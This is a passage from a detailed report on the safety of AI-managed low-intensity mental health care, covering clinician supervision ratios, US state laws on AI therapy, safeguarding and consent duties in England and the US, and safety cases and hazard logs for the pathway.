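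At those rates, a 30-sentence summary would have a 36% chance of containing at least one invented sentence if errors were independent. Newer models may do better, but a summary of Denise's case has to cover weeks of conversation rather than one appointment, so there is more the model could leave out.

Omissions are harder to spot than inventions. Priya can question an odd statement, but she can't see from the page that Denise mentioned giving up her evening class. She has 15 minutes to make contact, which is too little time to read six weeks of transcripts.

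The service can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary software, rather than a language model, to provide the facts. The software can copy the scores, contact details and safety plan from the database and quote the triggering messages exactly, with a link to the surrounding conversation. The model might then suggest other passages for Priya to read, and if it misses one, she still has everything else.

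### When no clinician is free

Yang and Lin warn that escalating a high-risk patient and then leaving her on a waiting list for months creates an unethical "bridge to nowhere". They want each handover to be a closed loop, matched to actual clinical capacity. Their article is an opinion piece without trial data, but the point is hard to dispute, because detecting that a patient is in danger doesn't help her if she is then left waiting.

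Yang and Lin also want conservative thresholds for escalation, so a short-staffed service should limit how many patients it takes on rather than raise fewer alerts.

The limit is easy to estimate. Suppose the tier admits 100 patients a week and 30 of them eventually need a therapist, close to the share in Thew and colleagues' NHS data. The service has 15 therapists for these patients. Each gives 20 sessions a week, and a course takes 12 sessions, so 25 patients can start each week. The queue grows by 5 a week and reaches 260 after a year, a wait of more than ten weeks. To keep the queue from growing, the tier can admit no more than

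(15 × 20) / (12 × 0.30) ≈ 83 patients a week.

When no clinician is free to answer an urgent alert, Denise can't wait for the service to adjust its intake. If the alert goes on to the crisis team or emergency services, the chatbot should tell her so. It shouldn't resume therapy while she waits. The service should treat every such case as a safety incident, and stop admitting patients to the tier if these incidents keep happening.

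For less urgent cases, a named clinician should remain responsible for the patient and ring her regularly while she waits. The chatbot can continue exercises that seem to help, but the service should not count them as the treatment she is waiting for.

### How many patients one clinician can supervise

The number of patients a clinician can supervise depends mostly on what the clinician reads. Suppose a clinician has 25 hours a week for supervision and spends 20 minutes on each alert or review. In the earlier examples, danger alerts took about 0.4 minutes per patient per week. Reviewing flags for gradual deterioration would add about 1.3 minutes if 57.7% of patients needed one review during an average course of 8.6 weekly sessions.

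| What the clinician reads | Minutes per patient per week | Patients per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.8 | about 850 |
| Alerts and a five-minute weekly summary | 6.8 | about 220 |
| Alerts and 20 minutes of conversation | 21.8 | about 70 |

These are upper limits, because they leave no time for phoning anyone. They are also only calculations. Finding a safe ratio would require a study that assigned clinicians different caseloads and counted the deteriorating patients they missed.

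The Therabot trial offers little support for a high ratio of patients to clinicians. Nicholas Jacobson said at an FDA advisory meeting that people had monitored all the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). The trial therefore tested a chatbot under far closer supervision than a clinician with 850 patients could give.

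One speaker at that meeting, Chase Chick, runs a company whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when there are signs of abuse or danger. A committee member asked him how to stop companies from using too few people to meet a "human in the loop" requirement. He wanted regulations to require enough licensed staff for the number of users, but the summary includes no figure.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output when one's own judgement, or other evidence, should override it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This bias may be why the doctors who reviewed Sentinel's ratings largely agreed with them, or the agent's reasoning may have been good. Priya might do better if she read Denise's words and recorded her own view of the urgency before seeing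 the software's rating, but that would need testing in this setting.

Supervisors may also lose touch with routine cases. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports that after Polish doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. It is conjecture that therapists would lose skill in the same way, but a clinician who sees only the patients the software escalates will rarely see an ordinary recovery, and may find it harder to tell when one has stalled. A simple precaution would be for supervisors to treat a few low-intensity patients themselves.

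Clinicians can also be held responsible for decisions they don't have time to make. Yang and Lin divide liability among the manufacturer (for the algorithm), the institution (for training, workflow and a working escalation route) and the supervising clinician (for treatment decisions that follow an alert). This seems fair if the clinician has time to make those decisions. If a manager gives Priya 850 patients and she misses one, calling the miss her clinical decision would hide the manager's decision to give her so many patients.

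Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who is to blame when a tool causes harm. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the blame when the tool causes the harm directly. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that in practice liability usually falls on those who deploy the tool. Chick wanted licence holders to be held responsible for failing to keep up with the volume of users. This makes sense only if they can refuse more patients, so a service should give its supervisors the authority to close the tier to new admissions.

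### How much the law makes a clinician do

Some American states have begun to settle this by law. Their rules do not apply to Denise's service in England but could apply to one like Limbic's Unpacked.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations, make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans that they have not approved, or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that last ban would stop a therapist from using software to spot suicidal thoughts, which is one of the more useful things AI does in this pathway. Each violation can cost $10,000.

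The Illinois act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot that a service assigns to patients after a clinical assessment would be unlikely to qualify. Putting a doctor in charge may not avoid the act's restrictions either. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so neither its limits on how professionals use AI nor its permission to provide therapy applies to them.

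The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. It also bars clinicians from using AI in direct care, though they may use it to organise session notes if they independently check the result. An AI-written handover summary would probably need the same check.

Colorado permits more. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), in force since August, AI may communicate therapeutically with a client, but only if the clinician takes part in real time. Reading the conversation afterwards does not count. This condition defeats the purpose of the tier, because a clinician who has to sit through a 20-minute conversation saves no time by letting the AI lead it.

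Software in Colorado can still collect questionnaire scores for a clinician to review. The act also exempts self-help tools and some products that the FDA has authorised or chosen not to regulate strictly. But an exempt product must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so one that treats depression, as Unpacked does, seems not to qualify. Colorado has also barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

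Vermont comes closest to allowing the arrangement. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they review and approve any mental health services. It covers FDA-authorised products that a professional prescribes or recommends. The act does not specify whether a clinician can approve a whole course of treatment or must approve each conversation, and whether the tier is practical depends on this. A state advisory council is due to recommend further legislation by January 2027.

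Utah relies mainly on disclosure. According to Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (2026), a mental health chatbot there has to identify itself as AI and protect users' data. A company that files a detailed safety policy gains a defence against claims of unlicensed practice. One condition, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* (2025), is that a licensed therapist helped to develop and review the product. This involves a clinician in the design but does not necessarily make one available whenever a patient needs help.

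| State | What the law requires | Could an AI-managed tier operate? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A licensed professional conducts the therapy | No |
| Nevada | AI does administrative work only | No |
| Maine | AI does administrative and supporting work only | No |
| Rhode Island | AI may not make therapeutic decisions or interact with clients therapeutically | Probably not |
| Colorado | A clinician takes part live | Only with a clinician in every conversation |
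| Vermont | A professional reviews and approves services | Probably, depending on what counts as approval |
| Tennessee | AI may not pose as a qualified professional | Yes, under this law |
| Utah | AI identifies itself and protects data | Yes |

The Maine entry is based on Manatt Health's summary, and the Tennessee entry on Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Rhode Island's law starts in January 2027 according to Becker's Behavioral Health, but on 22 June 2026 according to Manatt Health and *Rhode Island*, a tracker by the law firm Orrick. Missouri's legislature has also sent the governor a ban on AI therapy chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

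A state without such a law can still sue under its medical licensing law, as Pennsylvania did in May 2026 after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. An AI-managed tier that told patients it was software would be in a stronger position, but it would still be treating patients, so a licensing law could still apply.

The bans prevent a company from hiring one clinician to supervise thousands of patients in name only, but they may also push people towards self-help apps that have no clinician to escalate to. Vermont's approach avoids some of that, but it needs to define review strictly enough that glancing at a dashboard doesn't count.

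Strict bans also make the tier hard to study, although Colorado and Vermont exempt supervised research. A proposed amendment from the Illinois General Assembly would do the same for academic medical centres until 2030, but it is not among the laws Manatt Health counted as enacted by mid-2026. It would allow AI only in addition to care from licensed professionals, so researchers in Illinois still couldn't trial a chatbot in place of a therapist.

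## Safeguarding, consent and confidentiality

Deterioration is a change in the patient's own condition, whereas safeguarding is about what someone is doing to the patient, or what may happen to someone else, who may not be a patient. A safeguarding concern can arise while the patient's symptoms are stable, and treating them won't remove it. For example, the PHQ-9 score of a patient with depression may fall even though her partner still controls her money and frightens the children.

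The escalation rules described earlier would send Denise to a clinician if her score rose or she sent a suicidal message, but they don't cover a patient who is afraid of her partner. The service needs a trigger for this too. It also needs a safeguarding lead, a trained staff member who decides with the clinician whom else to tell.

### Disclosures and inferences

A disclosure is something the patient states, such as "he keeps my bank card", while an inference is a conclusion the software draws from cues, such as a patient writing only when her partner is out and apologising for every purchase. Staff should see a disclosure in the patient's own words. An inference should lead to a question to the patient, and staff should record it as the software's guess until she answers.

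The software's inferences are wrong too often to pass straight to outside agencies. Suppose 5% of a tier's 8,000 patients live with an abusive partner, and the software detects this with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 320 of those 400 patients, along with 760 others. Referring everyone it flags could send social workers to 760 homes by mistake.

Software that responds only to explicit disclosures will miss people who mention problems in passing. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested this with three community mental health support workers. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time throughout. Two of the support workers set the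 minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside to deal with the person's safety.

| Model | Met the standard, cues in one message | Met the standard, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

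The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the cues were spread out. GPT-5.5 often detected something, since it at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out cues, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response.

A deployed service might do better, because Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions, memory and safety classifiers that companies add. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the other two Claude models, although one researcher's blind grading of 80 replies agreed closely with it. The scale also measures how strong a reply is, not whether it is safe to receive. A firm instruction to ring a domestic abuse helpline scores higher than a careful question, but could be worse if an abusive partner is holding the phone.

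### A child left at home, a partner who reads the phone, and a 15-year-old

The recommendations in these three invented cases come mostly from reasoning about how each could go wrong, because nobody seems to have tested such protocols in an AI-managed tier.

Tom is 34 and works nights, and his PHQ-9 score has fallen from 13 to 8. He tells the chatbot that he couldn't concentrate at work because his four-year-old had a cough when he left her asleep in the flat. English law sets no minimum age for leaving a child alone, but a parent commits an offence if doing so puts the child at risk.

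The chatbot may ask who is with Tom's daughter now and how soon an adult could reach her. If she is alone, the duty clinician should ring Tom immediately, and ring the police if no adult can reach her quickly. If she was alone last week but is not now, the clinician can ring him the next morning, then decide with the safeguarding lead whether to refer the family to the council's children's services. The chatbot should leave further questions to them. It must not promise Tom that it will keep this secret, or that nobody will take his daughter away.

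A police visit could frighten the child and end Tom's trust in the service, when he may need childcare at night instead. The clinician should therefore normally tell him about a referral before making it. If a parent were deliberately hurting a child, a warning would be dangerous because it would give the parent time to threaten the child into silence.

Contacting Denise can itself put her in danger, so the chatbot should first ask whether she is alone and can type safely, and drop the subject if she says no. Otherwise it may ask whether she is afraid of her partner, and whether she and the children are safe tonight. It must not promise that her partner can't see the conversation, because it has no control over her phone.

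If a patient may be experiencing domestic abuse, her named clinician and the safeguarding lead need to know, and a domestic abuse service can help if she agrees. British practitioners often use a checklist called DASH, and Peart and colleagues note that 14 or more "yes" answers would normally lead to a multi-agency meeting about the case. The software should not work through the checklist by itself, because questions about violence would stay on her screen, where her abuser could see them.

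Denise's partner would learn that she has talked to someone from a notification that mentions safeguarding, and might learn it from a voicemail or a helpline banner left in the chat. If Priya couldn't reach Denise after a suicidal message, Priya would ordinarily try the emergency contact, who may well be the partner. The service should ask Denise in private for a safe number, a safe time to ring and a harmless explanation for the call, and check these again every few weeks.

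Callum is 15 and gave a false date of birth to enter an adult service. A check against his NHS record should have caught this, but a service that relies on what patients type could miss it. In his second week he mentions his GCSEs. The chatbot may ask how old he is, whether he is safe at home, and whether an adult he trusts knows how he feels. It should not promise that his parents won't find out, or that he can stay in the service.

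The duty clinician should speak to him that day and arrange care from a children's service. Whether the clinician tells his parents depends partly on whether he is mature enough to understand the treatment and consent to it himself, which English law calls Gillick competence. It also depends on whether a parent is hurting him, because a call home could then put him in more danger. The service should stop the therapy exercises but keep his account open, because closing it, though technically simplest, would leave a distressed child with nobody. It should keep the conversation, the danger checks and a crisis number available until a clinician has taken over.

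### Duties in England

The Care Act 2014 requires a council to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult needs care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Denise's partner is abusing her, but the council may have no duty to enquire if her depression doesn't leave her needing care and support. The service then has to find her help in other ways, most of which need her agreement.

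The rules for children are broader. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026) summarises the current statutory guidance, which came out in March and covers everyone under 18 in England. Mondaq's *What Education Providers Need To Know* describes a duty to share information that has applied since 30 September 2026 to NHS trusts and providers working for them. These providers probably include a company that runs an AI tier under an NHS contract. Trusts and providers must share information relevant to a child's welfare with other agencies that could use it, unless sharing would harm the child more than withholding it. They do not need the parents' consent, and the child does not have to be at risk of significant harm. Tom's childcare problem and Denise's account of her partner frightening the children could both fall under this duty.

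Neither case would trigger the new duty to report child sexual abuse in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The duty does not cover physical or emotional abuse, as Clover and Webb-Jenkins note in *The Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, and it is not yet in force. In the Home Office's written answer *Offences against Children* (2026), a minister expected it to begin at least 12 months after the Act became law, so not before late April 2027.

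Once in force, it will require adults who do certain work with children, including healthcare professionals, to tell the police or the council as soon as practicable. They may wait up to seven days if a report would put the child in danger. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, failing to report will not be a crime but could lead to a ban on working with children. Anyone who deliberately stops someone else from reporting could face up to seven years in prison.

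Under the Act, a person has reason to suspect an offence only if they witness it, hear about it from a child, hear something suggesting that the speaker committed it, or come across certain images or recordings. Software's inference from Callum's mood does not count. On a literal reading, neither does a mother's statement that her brother abused her daughter, because she is neither the child nor the offender. The service would still have to act on both under its wider safeguarding duties. Mandate Now, a campaign group, proposed amendments that would have extended the reporting duty to any reasonable suspicion. This would protect more children, but it could also make it compulsory to report a classifier's false alarms.

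### Duties in the United States

Every American state has a law specifying who must report suspected child maltreatment, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2015). These laws often go further than the new English duty. Dakota County explains that Minnesota's law covers neglect as well as physical and sexual abuse, so a clinician there would probably have to report Tom. Some states have similar laws for adults. In California, a mandated reporter must act when an elderly or dependent adult tells them about abuse, according to a San Luis Obispo County handout (2016).

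The duty to protect other people from a patient began with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). California's supreme court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens, which may mean warning the potential victim or telling the police. In 1969 the patient in the case had told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a student, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. Some states now require therapists to act on such threats, while others only permit it. English law generally permits clinicians to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm to someone else, but has no equivalent general duty.

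The Californian duty also applied when a therapist should have recognised the threat but did not. Suppose Owen writes that he is going to hurt a former girlfriend, and the software misses the threat. If he attacks her, her lawyers could argue that a clinician supervising him properly would have read the message.

### Who receives a message that only software reads

Safeguarding duties fall on people and organisations. If Callum tells the chatbot at midnight that his football coach is abusing him, and no staff member sees the message until Monday, it is unclear whether anyone had a duty to report it before then.

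Neither country's authorities seem to have answered this. The English Act places its duty on "a person aged 18 or over", and the section on reporting does not mention software. On one reading, Callum has told nobody until a member of staff opens the message. On another, he has told the service's clinicians, as if he had posted them a letter that they left unopened. The first reading would give managers a reason to make sure that no one saw such messages, because the duty would then never arise. The government has promised guidance on the duty, which could settle the question.

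The information-sharing duty may be harder to avoid, because it applies to information an organisation "holds", and the service holds the transcripts it stores. But the duty applies only if the organisation also considers the information relevant, which presumably requires someone to look at it.

American law is no clearer. Minnesota's reporting duty extends to a professional's "delegate", but the word was probably meant for human assistants. California continues to add human occupations to its list of mandated reporters, most recently talent agents, managers and coaches through *AB-653 Child abuse* (2025). *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) notes that mandated-reporting laws do not currently bind language models. The company may still be liable, since people suing chatbot makers commonly argue that the companies had a duty to build reasonable safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie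 (2026).

A Californian bill would require a chatbot to stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the message, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The patient would get no reply while waiting for the review, so the service would need to display a fixed message with a crisis number.

A service shouldn't wait for a court ruling. It can measure its response time from when the message arrives, send every apparent disclosure to someone on duty, and specify who that person is in its contract with the software company.

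### What patients agree to

Denise can't consent properly to AI care unless she knows that software is treating her, who reads her messages, and when the service will tell other people what she has written. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, proposes a model law that would require companies to say clearly and regularly that their chatbots are not people.

What the service tells patients about who reads their messages has to match what staff do. "A clinician supervises your care" could lead Denise to think that someone read last night's message. It would be more honest to tell her that clinicians read the messages the software flags and a sample of the rest, so an ordinary message may go unread by staff. The service should also tell her that it may contact others if she, a child or someone else is in danger, and that it will talk to her first when that is safe.

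*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) proposes that when a user seems distressed, general-purpose chatbots show a gentle warning that they are not licensed therapists, with a link to confidential support. This suits a product with no clinicians behind it, but in an AI-managed tier the warning would send patients away from the people responsible for them, just as they were about to say something important. Denise should hear the limits of confidentiality from the clinician who first assesses her, and be able to look them up at any time.

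Consent also has to be freely given. If the chatbot is available tomorrow and a practitioner in ten weeks, a patient who dislikes the idea of AI may accept it only because of the wait. A service that is short of staff can't eliminate that difference, but it can avoid making it worse. Anyone who refuses AI care, or tries it and stops, should keep their place in the queue based on their original referral date. The service should publish the waiting times of people who refuse, so that patients know how long they are likely to wait before they decide.

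Patients may lose the capacity to make a decision they were able to make two months earlier. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies from the age of 16, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a decision. They are presumed to have capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and capacity is assessed separately for each decision. After a bottle of wine, Denise might be able to choose an exercise but not to weigh up whether to withdraw permission to contact her sister. Someone becoming manic might turn off every alert because he feels unusually well.

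Software can detect confused or suddenly different writing, but a clinician has to assess the patient's capacity. Neither an unwise choice nor a refusal to talk to the chatbot is evidence of incapacity. Until a clinician has made the assessment, the chatbot should delay any change to contact or monitoring settings that can wait. Asking patients in advance what they would want in a crisis also helps.

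### Whether monitoring stops people from talking

Patients may tell software things they would hide from a person. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virtual human interviewed people. Those who thought it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosure and showed sadness more intensely than those who thought a person was controlling it. Denise may lose some of this benefit if she learns that clinicians may read her messages.

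Fear of reports also keeps people from seeking help. Lippy and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted an American domestic violence hotline. Over a third said they had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report, and most of those whose situation had been reported said this made things worse. People helped by a report may have been less likely to call a hotline, so these figures could overstate the harm.

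A promise of confidentiality seems to make teenagers more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when the promise has limits. *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information* (Ford et al., 1997) randomised 562 American teenagers to hear recordings of a doctor's visit with an unconditional promise of confidentiality, a conditional one or none. With a promise of either kind, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, against 39% with none. But 72% were willing to return to a doctor who promised unconditional confidentiality, against 62% when the promise had exceptions. The teenagers were answering questions about an imagined visit, so the study did not measure real disclosures.

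Monitoring probably deters some people, but secret monitoring would be worse. The first unexpected phone call would reveal it, and the patient might then stop trusting clinicians as well as the chatbot. Patients might disclose more to an unmonitored chatbot, but nobody would act on what they disclosed. The best compromise is to limit who reads the messages and why. Managers, insurers and advertisers don't need to see what Denise writes about her partner, and EPIC also wants to stop companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant.

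### When help arrives uninvited

An unnecessary call from a clinician takes a few minutes of Denise's time, but an unnecessary police visit may frighten her children, alert her partner and stop her from ever mentioning suicide again. The threshold for sending the police should therefore be much higher than the 0.5% worked out earlier for a clinician's review. If a missed danger is only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, the same formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

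In the earlier staffing example, sending police for every alert would mean about 160 visits a week to people who were not in acute danger. A clinician can prevent most of these visits by talking to the patient first, except when a patient has described an immediate plan and can't be reached.

There is little direct evidence about police visits prompted by software. Facebook reported in 2018 that its suicide detection work had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year, but it did not say how many of them had been in danger or how the visits went.

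There is better evidence on involuntary admission, which can follow such a visit. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied involuntary psychiatric admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where chance largely determined which doctor evaluated each patient. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and of being charged with a violent crime. This undermines the assumption that the most forceful response to a doubtful case is the safest, though the result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit and may not hold in England.

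Black patients have more reason than white patients to fear that an alert will end in detention. UK government figures for the year to March 2023 show 228 detentions under the Mental Health Act for every 100,000 Black people, against 64 for every 100,000 white people. The figures don't show how much of the gap reflects differences in illness, earlier care or treatment by the authorities. A classifier that misreads some groups' ways of speaking would widen the gap. A service should record every emergency visit it requests, including what the visit found, the patient's ethnicity and the patient's account of the visit.

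### Children and the low-risk tier

Callum will not be the only child to try this. Peart and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used AI assistants for mental health advice. Guidance over the past two years has mostly urged caution. In its 2025 health advisories, the American Psychological Association called for protections designed for adolescents and warned against using chatbots and wellness apps in place of qualified care. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Stanford's Brainstorm lab judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, partly because the chatbots missed warning signs that built up over long conversations.

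American legislatures have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. They introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and passed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators who know a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to remind the user every three hours to take a break, as ZwillGen explains. Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The law would be little use to Callum, because the duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows his age and, as Peart and colleagues point out, the protocol need not cover distress that emerges indirectly.

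An adult tier should exclude children by checking age at entry, and refer any it discovers later to a children's service. Its prediction model, treatment and alert thresholds were all developed for adults. A tier for children could be worth testing, with its own trials, staff trained in child safeguarding, and rules, written with young people's help, on when the service tells their parents.

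## The safety case for the whole pathway

Age checks, alert thresholds and staff rotas each control part of the risk, but someone has to show that together they are enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Writing one makes the people running a service state assumptions they might otherwise never examine, such as that someone will read the alerts on a bank holiday.

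### The argument, claim by claim

A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For Denise's service, the top claim might be that the pathway is acceptably safe for adults whom a clinician has assessed as suitable for low-intensity treatment, in a tier of up to 8,000 patients, with a clinician on duty at all hours. If a manager cuts the night shift, the claim no longer describes the service and the evidence for it no longer applies.

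| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: the tier admits only patients who can safely start there | A clinician's safety assessment of every patient; recovery in the tier compared with the model's predictions | Patients like Ruth enter without anyone asking about suicide |
| Treatment: AI care is no more harmful than the care patients would otherwise have | A randomised trial against that care, counting deterioration and dropout | The trial tested an older model or healthier patients |
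| Detection: the checks find deterioration in time | Sensitivity over whole courses of treatment; reviews of unflagged patients | One weakness makes every check miss the same people |
| Escalation: each alert reaches someone who can act | Acceptance times, including at night; unannounced drills | Staff raise the threshold to shorten the queue |
| Response: the patient gets suitable care | Time to contact; what happened to each patient afterwards | Patients step up into a queue that lasts months |

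The top claim holds only if all five hold. Suppose the software detects 90% of emergencies, clinicians accept 95% of those alerts in time, and they then reach 85% of the patients whose alerts they accept. Only about 73% of patients in danger would get a timely call (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85), even though the supplier could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

### Safety cases for systems that talk to patients

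Aftab's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), presents a safety case for a prototype chatbot that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. The safety case covers the hazards of the chatbot giving a wrong dose or no dose. A wrong dose could be catastrophic if, for example, a woman enters her weight in pounds and the software reads it as kilograms. The controls include asking explicitly for kilograms, reading the values back to her, and testing the calculation at its limits.

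The chatbot can misread a value with high confidence, and it has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Aftab marks the goal that covers this problem as "undeveloped", so readers can see that this part of the argument is unfinished and doesn't yet support the top claim. Denise's service would probably have to leave a goal open too, because nobody has shown that software can reliably detect indirect signs of suicidal thinking over several weeks.

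The thesis also analyses a voice agent in use at several NHS trusts, under the pseudonym Hinata. Hinata telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms, and decides whether the hospital needs to see them again. To find hazards, Aftab took each flow of information in the system and asked what would happen if it never arrived, arrived when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or contained the wrong value. The same questions would help the service find hazards in Denise's alert, which might give her partner's number instead of hers or arrive after the clinician's shift has ended.

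Hinata's developers and clinicians scored each hazard by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, both rated from 1 to 5. Failing to refer a patient with warning signs scored 8 (4 × 2), which is "undesirable", because a missed retinal detachment can cause permanent loss of sight. An unnecessary referral scored 4 (2 × 2), which is acceptable.

The low likelihood of a missed referral depends on controls that Aftab calls independent, including a sensitive language-understanding model, a summary that the agent reads back to the patient, and human review. But Aftab also found that most of the potentially hazardous failures began in the language-understanding model. Staff review calls when the software is uncertain, plus a routine sample, so most calls that it misinterprets with high confidence may go unreviewed. A patient who tries to correct the summary also has to do so through the same software.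 Aftab tested the safety case by interviewing three people who knew the system or the pathway, which is useful feedback but not an independent audit.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies a method called AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that advises clinicians on sepsis treatment. AMLAS links each hazard in the clinical pathway to a requirement that the machine-learning model has to meet. The paper also cites a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury that showed possible harm in some contexts, so a hazard log should include harm from the alerts as well as the illnesses they are meant to catch.

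### Three entries in a hazard log

The hazard log records each way the pathway could hurt someone. These invented entries are for a tier of 8,000 patients.

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses acute danger | Indirect wording, or earlier remarks it no longer has | A suicide attempt that nobody tried to prevent | Separate checks, a safety plan for everyone, and regular human contact | High: at 90% sensitivity, about 42 acutely unwell patients a year go unflagged |
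| An alert reaches nobody | A telephone fault or a gap in the rota | Help comes too late | A second clinician after five minutes; automatic test alerts | Medium: one fault could cut off both clinicians |
| An update makes detection worse | The supplier changes the language model | The service misses patients it used to catch | A fixed version, repeated safety tests, and a gradual launch | Medium: the tests may be too small to reveal rare faults |

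The first entry shows why a control should not automatically reduce a risk to "low". The service would need a named senior clinician to decide whether missing 42 patients is acceptable and record the reasons.

### Who has to write all this down

England has two clinical safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must run a proportionate risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Care organisations need their own process for managing the risks of putting the product into use. In Denise's case, the company would have to show what its software can detect, and the NHS trust would have to show that someone is on duty to receive the alerts, including at night.

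A manufacturer uses a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log to demonstrate compliance. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the log must track each hazard through discovery, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, and show when anyone changed an entry.

By law, organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, both from 2018. However, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required", and its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* calls the standards mandatory. Legislation in force since July 2025 allows new standards to carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

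Those revisions are overdue for AI, because services still have to apply standards from 2018 to models that suppliers may change several times a year. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for breaking the rules. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

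ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Manufacturers often divide the likelihood into two parts:

P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, given that situation).

If the software misses 10% of messages like Denise's, and 2% of missed messages lead to serious harm, the probability of harm is 0.2% per such message. Better detection lowers the first number, and a good safety plan lowers the second. ISO 14971 ranks removing a hazard through design first, adding protective measures second, and relying on warnings last, so telling suicidal patients not to depend on a chatbot is the weakest kind of control. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

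### When several checks miss the same patient

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous messages. If their misses are independent, both checks miss a message 1% of the time. But suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a turn of phrase that neither check understands. The shared cause defeats both checks on 5% of messages. On the other 95%, each check still misses about 5.3% for reasons of its own, so

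P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

The second check halves the misses, whereas it would cut them by nine tenths if the two checks failed independently. In the tier of 8,000, where 8 patients become acutely unwell each week, the two checks would miss about 22 people a year instead of 4. Adding a third check with the same weakness would only reduce this to 21, because the shared cause would still make all three fail. A third check that failed for unrelated reasons, perhaps a regular call from a practitioner, would reduce it to about 2 if it also missed 10%.

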